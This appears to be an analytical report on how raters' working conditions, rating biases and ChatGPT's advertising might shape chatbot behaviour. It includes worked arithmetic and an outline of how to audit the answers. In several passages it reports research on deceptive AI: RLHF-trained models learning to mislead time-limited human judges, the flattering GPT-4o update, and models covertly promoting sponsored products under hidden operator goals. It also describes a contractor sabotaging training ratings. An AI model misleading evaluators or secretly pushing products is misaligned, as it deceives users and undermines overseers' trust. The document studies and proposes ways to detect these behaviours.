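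Google told the Guardian that raters work for its suppliers and that their ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems perform. It said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a hurried rating cannot by itself change Gemini. But managers may still use such measures to choose between versions of a model, as OpenAI's managers did with A/B tests, and Google denied only a direct effect. Some of GlobalLogic's other work seems to be used for training. The Nation (2025) describes Rachael Sawyer's project as training Google's AI to filter out violent and hateful content, including child sexual abuse material. GlobalLogic sent Sawyer a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She didn't sign it, and her conditions stayed the same.

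Some workers who complained about pay lost their jobs. A complaint covered by Fortune (2025) alleges that GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead, for bringing up pay, and that this discouraged his colleagues from exercising their rights. Later that year, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI were dismissed and told that the project was being ramped down. Many of them thought the real reason was their complaints about pay, according to Tom's Hardware, citing WIRED, and two took the matter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for such disputes. Google replied that GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions.

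These disputes are not evidence about Gemini's answers, but they could matter indirectly. Raters who fear dismissal are less likely to tell a manager that an instruction makes no sense, so everyone may keep following it.

### Outlier's timers

Outlier, Scale AI's platform, has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to the privacy group noyb. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, a British student called John, said he did 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, which works out to $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers estimated their true hourly pay at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

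Outlier's payment rules give raters a reason to hurry. An on-screen timer records their work. When the time for a task runs out, they can abandon it or carry on at a lower rate, and on some projects they get nothing if they haven't finished after a further period. A teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of the two faults the system had flagged, but could not find the other and faced getting no pay.

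DiPLab, a research group on platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software for workers, describe similar rules in an October 2026 report that draws on 35 interviews with Outlier workers in Europe. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports that tasks usually had a limit of around 20 minutes, and that workers who overran received half pay. A former worker, called Clara in the article, said she finished each task as fast as she could and went straight to the next because otherwise other people would take the work. Outlier releases tasks in batches that many workers see at once, and it does not pay them for waiting.

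The incentive to skip a check depends on how the half-pay rule works. Suppose a 20-minute task pays $5, or $15 an hour, and checking the facts properly would take 25 minutes. If the rule halves the pay for the whole task, a careful rater earns $6 an hour. If it halves the pay only for the extra five minutes, the rater earns $13.50 an hour. Only the first version is a large pay cut, and it is unclear from the interviews which one Outlier used.

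Three lawsuits in California concern Scale AI's treatment of its workers. The first, from October 2024, alleges that Scale AI, Outlier and the staffing firm HireArt dismissed more than 500 people without the required 60 days' notice. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contractor, accused Scale AI of wrongly classifying employees as independent contractors and of wage theft, alleging that it promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. A San Diego annotator sued the following month over unpaid overtime and rest breaks. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about accusations of wage theft, the company replied but did not answer the specific questions.

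Surveillance is a newer complaint. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* alleges that Scale AI collects huge amounts of personal data and makes workers go through invasive biometric checks to earn money. The complaints also say that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and others ran while people worked, and that Scale AI never answered workers' requests for their data. Rijo's (2026) *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* reports that Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that it discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

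Monitoring raters' work might affect their ratings, though an advertising tracker has no obvious effect. Carrer reports that an automated system uses data on workers' performance and behaviour to decide who gets tasks. If it gives more tasks to faster workers, they will produce a growing share of the ratings. Workers quoted in Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* said monitoring tools could track their activity and take screenshots. A source familiar with the company said the tools are meant to ensure that people are paid correctly. Scale AI said that contributors choose when and how they take part.

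Outlier also cannot always be sure who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms. Someone who buys an account may know less about law or chemistry than the person who passed the entry test. The extent of the trade and its effect on the ratings are unknown.

### Raters who let AI do the rating

Cox (2026) reported on 22 September that some contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three people doing work for OpenAI. All three said that reviewers must not use AI, and two said that people had been dismissed for it. One said they saw people using AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to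 give a rate. According to one of the documents, some projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

Senior reviewers check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use detection software, because it is unreliable, or to tell a worker which signs made them suspicious. These checks are better at catching AI-written comments than AI-made choices, because a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and waits a few minutes before clicking leaves almost no sign of having done so.

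Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a vendor. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting their use, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model to do it. The study was small, and people are more tempted to use AI to write a summary than to choose between two answers, so the figure is not a good estimate of how many of OpenAI's contractors use it.

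It is also unclear whether poor conditions cause people to cheat. The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Boredom may explain this just as well as low pay, and at least one reviewer on OpenAI's Project Lily earned more than $50 an hour. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, was instead trying to sabotage the training by clicking at random or choosing the worst answer, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

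### Random error and shared bias

The saboteur's doubt has some basis in arithmetic. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and that haste flips 20% of all ratings at random. A now wins

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of the time. The first product counts A's wins that survive, and the second counts B's wins that turn into wins for A. The signal is weaker, but it still points to A. A reward model trained on these ratings would score A higher by 0.75 points, compared with 1.39 if every rater had been careful.

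Random clicking does less damage than deliberately flipping ratings. If 10% of ratings come from people who click without looking, A wins 77% of the time. If that 10% instead comes from saboteurs who always pick the opposite of what a careful rater would choose, A wins 74% of the time. Saboteurs would have to supply more than half of all ratings for B to win more often than A.

Shared bias works differently. Suppose one answer is confident and wrong, and careful raters choose it only 30% of the time. Hurried raters don't check the facts, so 40% of all ratings go to whichever answer sounds more confident. The wrong answer now wins

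0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58

or 58% of the time. The direction has reversed, and training will make the model more likely to give confident wrong answers. In this example the reversal happens once the biased ratings exceed about 29% of the total. When careful raters are nearly indifferent, far fewer will do. An answer that they choose 48% of the time wins a majority once 4% of ratings automatically go to it.

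Vendors often collect several ratings of the same pair and keep the majority choice. This reduces random error but makes shared bias worse, as the table shows for five independent ratings.

| Answer | Careful raters choose it | After the disturbance | Majority of five chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, with 20% of ratings flipped at random | 80% | 68% | 81% |
| Confident wrong answer, with 40% of ratings going to the confident one | 30% | 58% | 65% |

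Collecting more data has the same effect. With enough ratings, an engineer can estimate the 68% very precisely and recover most of what the noise hid. The estimate of the 58% also becomes more precise, but it stays wrong. In the measurement theory terms that Harvey and colleagues use, such ratings are reliable, because they can be repeated, but not valid, because they are wrong.

Raters who use AI mostly add shared bias, because people who consult the same chatbot will tend to get the same mistake, whereas people who misread an answer themselves will do so in many ways. Even so, if 10% of ratings came from a chatbot that always preferred the longer answer, the result would change only for fairly close choices. A longer answer that people chose 48% of the time would win with 53% of the ratings, but one that they chose 30% of the time would still lose, with 37%.

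Haste can also reverse the result without giving anyone a new bias. Take a plain, correct answer and a friendly one with an error in it. Raters who notice the error choose the correct answer. Those who miss it choose the friendly answer 60% of the time. If raters have time to notice the error in 80% of cases, the correct answer wins 88% of the time. If they notice it in only 15% of cases, the correct answer wins

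0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.49

and the friendly one is slightly ahead. The raters like friendliness exactly as much as before, but nothing now holds that preference in check. This is probably the most plausible way for a time limit to reach a model's behaviour, because tone and length are visible at a glance and a false claim takes time to find.

Knowing that raters were tired or badly paid is therefore not enough to predict any particular behaviour. Someone who claims that haste made a chatbot flattering needs evidence that raters choose flattering answers more often when they are hurried. An AI firm could test this quite cheaply by giving two groups of raters the same pairs of answers with different time limits, training a reward model on each group's choices and comparing the resulting chatbots. None of the investigations of Google's raters, Outlier or OpenAI's contractors includes such a comparison.

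### Biases that researchers have measured

The evidence that raters have biases is stronger than the evidence that bad conditions cause them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It concluded that workers in insecure jobs tend to give the answer they think the client wants rather than their honest judgement, because disagreement can cost them money. Raters working for the same client share this bias, since they are all guessing at the same client's wishes. Its direction depends on what they believe the client wants, so it could lead them to reward warmth or to mark down flattery.

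The same review describes a shift from writing labels to checking labels suggested by a model. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to disagree with it, which takes more work. Managers also commonly select workers for speed and agreement with others, which would tend to remove people who stop to object. But most of the reviewed research concerns annotation in general, so it does not show how often these biases affect the ratings used to train ChatGPT or Gemini.

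Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad annotations: plain error, ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could do with the information provided, subjective judgement, and differences that come from who the annotator is. More time might reduce plain error, but it would not help with an ambiguous instruction, which a better-paid worker would misread just as easily.

The experiment most relevant to time limits is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on raters' preferences. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether models' answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1% on the reading questions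 and 18.3% on the programming problems. All the judges had a time limit, so the experiment cannot show how much a longer one would have reduced the effect.

Confident wording also misleads raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted the raters' view of how many factual errors an answer contained. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. Their findings are close to the invented 58% example, but they did not vary the raters' pay or time.

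Length is another visible quality that training can pick up. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning alone. A chatbot that writes too much may therefore have learned this from its raters. But the finding does not show whether raters valued detail or took length as a quick sign of effort.

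Research on pay gives little support to the idea that higher wages alone would improve ratings. Mason and Watts found in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009) that paying more per task made people do more tasks but not better ones. Ho and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that Mechanical Turk workers did better when they could earn a bonus for good performance, provided that extra effort could improve the result. Both studies predate chatbots and used short online jobs, so they are weak evidence about someone who has lived on $15 an hour for two years. Higher pay might also keep experienced raters from leaving, which a short experiment would miss.

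Low pay is a reason to object to how a firm treats its raters, whether or not it affects their ratings. But the rules that decide when a rater loses money seem more likely to explain a model's behaviour than the hourly wage. For example, Outlier times its raters and penalises slow work, so a rater who takes the time to check facts can lose money.

### The "delve" claim

The best-known attempt to trace a chatbot's habit to its data workers concerns the word "delve". In early 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT used it far more than most writers do, and that it was spreading through scientific papers. That April Paul Graham, an American investor, wrote on X that seeing the word in an email made him suspect ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians objected that "delve" is ordinary formal English in their country. The Guardian journalist Alex Hern then proposed that ChatGPT had learned to write slightly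 like its African trainers, because AI firms hire cheap labour in Africa to train their models and "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

Kobak and colleagues compared the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts over time. From the excess use of certain words, they estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The word "delves" appeared more than 20 times as often as earlier trends would predict. But word counts can't establish why models overuse these words, because most explanations would predict the same counts.

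Hern's explanation holds only if African workers rated or wrote answers for the models in question, in large enough numbers to matter, and favoured "delve" more than other raters did. Engineers must also have trained the models on that work, and the training must have produced the models' habit of using the word.

The documented link between OpenAI and Kenya does not establish these steps. Sama's workers in Nairobi labelled abusive passages to train a classifier. A label such as "extremely graphic violence" contains no prose for a chatbot to imitate and records no preference between two answers. Kenya's variety of English also differs from Nigeria's. OpenAI may have used other African workers to rate or write answers, but the Sama documents are not evidence that it did.

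The effect also depends on how much of the data Nigerian workers supply. Suppose two answers differ only in the word "delve", and Nigerian raters choose the one containing it 60% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 48% of the time. Nigerians would then have to supply more than a sixth of the ratings before the reward model began to favour the word. If they wrote the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, a smaller share might be enough, because the model would copy the word directly. Nobody outside the firms knows what share of the ratings or the example answers comes from Nigerians.

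Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, both then at Florida State University, made the most direct attempt to find out why language models overuse certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025) they identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", whose rise in scientific abstracts is probably due to language models. They found no evidence that the overuse came from the models' architecture, the choice of algorithm or the training data, but comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback. They then ran an exploratory online experiment on whether people prefer text containing these words, and participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the others. One possible reason is that "delve" had by then become notorious as a sign of AI writing, which would have made it a poor word for the test.

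Juzek and Ward's second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), gave firmer results. They used Meta's Llama to develop a way to detect words that a model may have come to prefer through human feedback. They then imitated the feedback procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained some of these words. This makes it quite likely that a bias shared by raters contributes to the overuse of some words.

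Neither study could examine the ratings OpenAI used or establish where its raters lived. The results support the general claim that feedback can shape a model's vocabulary, but they do not settle the claim about African raters. That claim could be tested further without OpenAI's help. If Nigerian English were the source, most of the other overused words should also be more common in Nigeria than elsewhere, and Nigerian raters should favour them more strongly than British or American raters reading the same texts. If raters everywhere favour them about equally, a shared idea of what sounds educated would be the better explanation.

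Even if the word were confirmed to come from Nigerian raters, that would not show that poor working conditions changed ChatGPT's behaviour. Nigerian raters with high wages and unlimited time would presumably still use Nigerian English. The commercial motive would have affected the earlier decision to hire where labour is cheap, and the word would have come from the dialect of the people hired.

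## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Advertisers pay for views, clicks and sales, so OpenAI now has an interest in what its users buy. It has promised that this interest will not affect ChatGPT's answers. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update before investigators looked for a motive. With advertising the motive is obvious, but nobody has yet shown that the answers have changed.

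### Who sees the ads

Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published about three weeks before the ads launched, OpenAI said that ads would let more people use its tools with fewer limits. Customers on more expensive plans see no ads. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, based on the age on the account and a model that estimates age from signs such as the topics a person discusses. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free plan can also turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

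The ads soon spread beyond the United States. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to the updates in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

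OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion at the end of August. OpenAI's advertising income was then $1 billion a year, or roughly $1 per user, counting the many who see no ads. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year, so OpenAI has a lot of room to earn more from each user, and reason to try. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported, citing three people familiar with the agreements, that advertisers would be able to bid through the two companies' software.

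### How OpenAI chooses an ad

The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look for ads that might fit.
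2. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Checks and filters assess how relevant each ad is and whether people are likely to respond to it. They also enforce the advertising rules, manage campaign budgets and remove duplicates.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A final check drops ads that are inappropriate or arrive too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the answer.

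Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation in which they want to appear, but OpenAI does not guarantee them a place there. They set a maximum bid, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. The guide describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" without giving a formula. In a common version of such an auction, the ad with the highest score wins, where

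score = bid × relevance

and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won:

price = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

Suppose a user asks for dinner recipes. A meal-kit company bids $5 for an ad with a relevance of 0.4, so it scores 2.0. A grocer bids $4 for an ad with a relevance of 0.6, so it scores 2.4. The grocer wins despite its lower bid and pays 2.0/0.6, or about $3.33, for a click. But if the meal-kit company raised its bid to $6.50, it would score 2.6 and win with the less relevant ad.

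When OpenAI launched ads in February, it said it would show the most relevant ad first. Its help page now lists advertisers' bids among the factors it considers in choosing ads.

The system always uses the current conversation to choose ads. If users leave personalisation on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of them and the ads they have clicked or hidden. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. Advertisers can, however, supply their own data for targeting. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports on tests by 404 Media, which bought ads and found that an advertiser could upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers and target the ChatGPT users on it. OpenAI replied that such targeting requires at least 25,000 matched users, and that it usually deletes the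 uploaded files within 24 hours.

When personalisation is on, the system can also use ChatGPT's own replies to choose ads. An answer that mentions hiking boots may therefore make an ad for boots more likely, even if ads don't affect answers. This gives OpenAI a possible reason to prefer answers that mention things people can buy.

### The rules on health and finance

In January OpenAI said that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It narrowed that rule in April, when it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026).

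| Subject | January and February 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of ads on answers | None | None |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Depends on relevance and bids, among other factors |
| Health | No ads near health or mental health | No ads near personal health or mental health |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | No ads near regulated topics | Not blocked by default |
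| Position | Below the answer | Below the answer, and in a test while ChatGPT generates an image |

OpenAI has also widened the range of advertisers. In the United States, it may now approve ads for health insurance, dietary supplements, hospitals, medical tests, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. Licensed American lawyers can advertise too. OpenAI still bans most advertising for these services outside the country, and it bans political and debt settlement ads everywhere.

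The policy still excludes conversations in which someone reveals a serious illness, grief, unstable housing or severe money trouble. Someone who asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works could see a lender's ad, but someone who writes that they are about to lose their home should not. But many worried people ask general questions. Someone who has just found a lump may ask only what usually causes lumps, and the system would have to guess that the question is personal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had already asked in *OpenAI's New Business Model* how a chatbot could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions.

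OpenAI described the April change as "a more precise approach", which is fair, since the rule separates a general question about mortgages from a personal crisis. The change also allowed ads in conversations where banks, insurers and law firms would presumably pay well to appear. Either precision or revenue could explain the rule, so it is impossible to tell from the change alone which mattered more. OpenAI was more open about commercial motives in a September revision, which clarified that it can refuse ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position".

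### What the promise about answers covers

OpenAI first stated its central promise about ads in January: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It has since changed the wording but not the substance. In support, the company says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its answer, so a user who wants to discuss the ad has to share it with the chatbot first.

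If the technical claim is true, it rules out the most direct kind of influence, in which an advertiser's text enters the model's instructions while the model is writing an answer. Influence at earlier stages would still be possible. Engineers could train the model with a reward for answers that lead to clicks, then run it on servers with no connection to the ad system. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which would exclude such a reward, but outsiders cannot check what goes into training.

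It is harder to rule out that ad revenue affects which version of a model OpenAI releases. For example, OpenAI could A/B test two versions that users like equally. If one mentioned products slightly more often, so that ads appeared under 14% of its answers instead of 13%, it would earn about 8% more from ads, assuming each ad brought in the same amount. A manager who saw the revenue figures might choose that version without favouring any advertiser or asking anyone to change an answer. OpenAI could then sincerely say that ads did not influence ChatGPT's answers, even though ad revenue had helped decide which version users got. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, but the possibility is worth considering because users' reactions in A/B tests helped decide the release of the flattering GPT-4o update.

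OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise does not cover the number of daily users, and someone who asks one question every morning counts as a daily user while spending only a few minutes a week with the chatbot. OpenAI's leaders could therefore have pursued the 5% increase in daily users they wanted in late 2025 without breaking the promise.

In March OpenAI reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it published no figures. Trust is also a poor measure of hidden influence, because people who do not notice that an answer favours a product have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

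### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 and explained why in a New York Times guest essay that Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* called "scathing". She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, believing it had no hidden agenda, and that advertising based on this record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She did not object to all advertising, and thought OpenAI's first ads would probably follow the company's principles. But she expected the income to give the company a growing incentive to override those principles, and pointed to Facebook, whose early promises about users' control over their data had eroded.

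Most of this is prediction, so it depends more on Hitzig's reasoning than on what she saw at work. She also wrote that OpenAI already optimises for daily users, citing press reports. Her essay therefore does not independently confirm those reports, though it may make them slightly more credible, since an employee might have known if they were wrong.

Two months later, OpenAI loosened the health and finance rules, as Hitzig's prediction would suggest. The change also fits OpenAI's own account, because the firm had said at launch that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". A change to the promise about answers would be much stronger evidence for Hitzig's view, but OpenAI has not changed that promise.

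OpenAI responds to her argument in general terms in its principles. It says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, lets people control personalisation, and will always offer a way to avoid ads. It also argues that without ads, people who cannot pay would face tighter limits. Avoiding those limits is a real benefit, but it does not answer the argument about incentives, since a firm can introduce ads for a good reason and later come to depend on the income.

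### Anthropic's decision to do without ads

Anthropic, by contrast, has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares several firms' official positions as of May. Under the pledge, users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and the answers will not include third-party product placements that users did not request.

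Anthropic's decision not to sell ads is commercial as well as a statement of principle. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes Anthropic as betting that ads in ChatGPT will change consumers' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both bought advertisements during the Super Bowl. A firm that tracks social media found that Anthropic's were better received, while much of the discussion of OpenAI's criticised the company's plans for ads. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and developers, so it gives up relatively little income by not selling ads, and the decision helps distinguish it from a larger rival.

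A firm that wants to protect its users and a firm that wants to win customers from ChatGPT would be about equally likely to make Anthropic's pledge. Commercial pressure can evidently lead firms to different decisions, depending on who pays them. The pledge could become more expensive to keep if Anthropic came to rely on non-paying users of Claude.

### Outside measurements of the ads

Outsiders have counted ads, with different results. For Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, a reporter asked 500 questions in the ChatGPT mobile app, and about one in five of those that opened a new conversation produced an ad. The marketing company Evertune reviewed more than 400,000 responses, and Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reported that about 13% of them had ads underneath, compared with only 6.7% of the responses to prompts about games. The rate depends on what people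 ask, and neither set of questions was a random sample of real use.

The most careful measurement of ads in ChatGPT is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a study that academic researchers Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa published with Ro Encarnación in August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers set up 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, and used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) later discussed who sees the ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

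Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds to 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If the lower-income account saw an ad in 5% of its conversations, the higher-income one would see one in about 1.9%.

The researchers could not tell why this happened. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations, so the result is not evidence that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. They found no significant relationship with race, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

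None of these three measurements tests whether advertising changed the answers. The academic study found that ads were clearly separate from the response text, which supports OpenAI's promise about labelling, but an answer can still favour an advertiser when the ad is in a labelled box underneath.

*ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that the visibility of its clients' brands in ChatGPT's responses began to shift on 1 December 2025, and calls this a "smoking gun". The shift is weak evidence, closer to what Van Evera calls a "straw in the wind". OpenAI was working hard to improve its models that December under Altman's "code red", and a new model or a change to web search could easily alter which brands appear. The first ads also did not run until 70 days after the shift began. To connect the shift to advertising,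 Seer would need to show that future advertisers gained more visibility than similar brands that never bought an ad.

### Experiments on models that have something to sell

Researchers can create the conflict of interest themselves and observe what a model does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (April 2026), Salvi and colleagues had people choose books from a selection in which some were sponsored. They compared models told to promote the sponsored books with models that only placed those books among the others. The paper showed that models readily follow instructions to sell.

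This comparison separates two forms of chatbot advertising, displaying a product and having the model promote it. A sponsored book may benefit simply from being seen, like a product on a supermarket's best shelf. A model that promotes the book can also fit its arguments to what the customer has just revealed. The study found a 96-point gap in superlatives and emotional language, so the persuading models must have used such language for at least 96% of the sponsored products and at most 4% of the others. The instruction therefore changed nearly every description, which an outside tester could probably detect.

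*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu et al., 2026) examines how models handle conflicts of interest between the user and the company that deploys them. This is a more demanding test than counting recommendations, because a model that recommends a sponsored product may be doing its job well if that product is also the best one for the customer. If the product costs more and is no better, the recommendation benefits only the seller.

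A replication in May 2026 covered twelve models and found that a short prompt from the user removed the effect of sponsorship. This helps only people who suspect a problem and know what to type. It may also fail if a firm instructs its chatbot to disregard such prompts. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) points out that developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's requests.

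These experiments are good evidence of what models do when instructed to sell, but they are not evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such an instruction. If OpenAI's description of its system is accurate, the chat model receives neither the ad nor an instruction to promote it.

The findings may apply more directly to a newer product, Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that represent a business and talk to people who have clicked on its ad. OpenAI announced a test of them in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT's own responses, whereas a business sponsors an agent to sell something. A user who moves from ChatGPT to an agent in the same app may not adjust their trust accordingly. Shops already use similar chatbots, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* cites research that found third-party chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites.

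### How to test the answers

Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise by checking whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often after the company starts advertising. They would also need to compare these answers with answers from accounts that see no ads, because a company may launch a product and attract new reviews in the same month it buys ads.

OpenAI says that switching ads off does not change how ChatGPT answers. Testers could check this by creating a set of new free accounts and switching ads off for a random half. They would have to avoid questions that need the tools an account loses when ads are off. Free accounts with ads off would be a better comparison than paid accounts, which may use a different model, but including paid accounts as a third group would show whether answers had shifted across the whole free plan.

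The calculation is

effect = (change on accounts with ads) − (change on accounts without ads)

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain mattress in 20% of relevant answers, both on accounts with ads and on accounts without. After the manufacturer starts advertising, the figure rises to 26% on accounts with ads and 23% on accounts without. The 3-point rise common to both probably comes from something else, such as good reviews, and the extra 3 points on accounts with ads are the apparent effect of advertising.

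Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, testers would need about 6,000 in each of the four groups (with and without ads, before and after), or 24,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if answers from the same account tended to be similar. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* involved more than 120,000 conversations, so academic researchers could manage a test of this size. They should repeat it for several advertisers and include rival brands that do not advertise, in case the ads setting affects recommendations for some unrelated reason.

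The May replication suggests an easier check, which is to ask the same shopping questions with and without the short prompt that removed the effect of sponsorship. If ChatGPT had a hidden instruction to sell, the prompt should make advertisers' products less common in its answers. The prompt might also make any model more cautious about recommending brands, so testers would also have to try it on a model they know has no such instruction.

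Testers would also need to know how often their method gives a false alarm. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* treats detecting hidden goals as a classification problem, in which an auditor sees only a chatbot's answers and must decide whether its operator has given it a concealed goal. It uses a controlled dataset built with 15 models from five families. If testers try their method on models whose instructions they know, they can measure how often it misses a hidden goal and how often it flags a model that has none.

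If advertisers gained nothing in these tests, that would be fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT was not favouring them at the time. It could still have begun to mention products more often in general. If OpenAI chose a version that mentioned more products of every kind and gave it to all users, accounts with and without ads would change together and the calculated effect would be zero. Testers could count product mentions before and after each new model, but people's tastes and the model's other abilities change too. To establish the cause, they would need OpenAI's own A/B results and a record of whether the managers who approved the release could see advertising revenue in those results.
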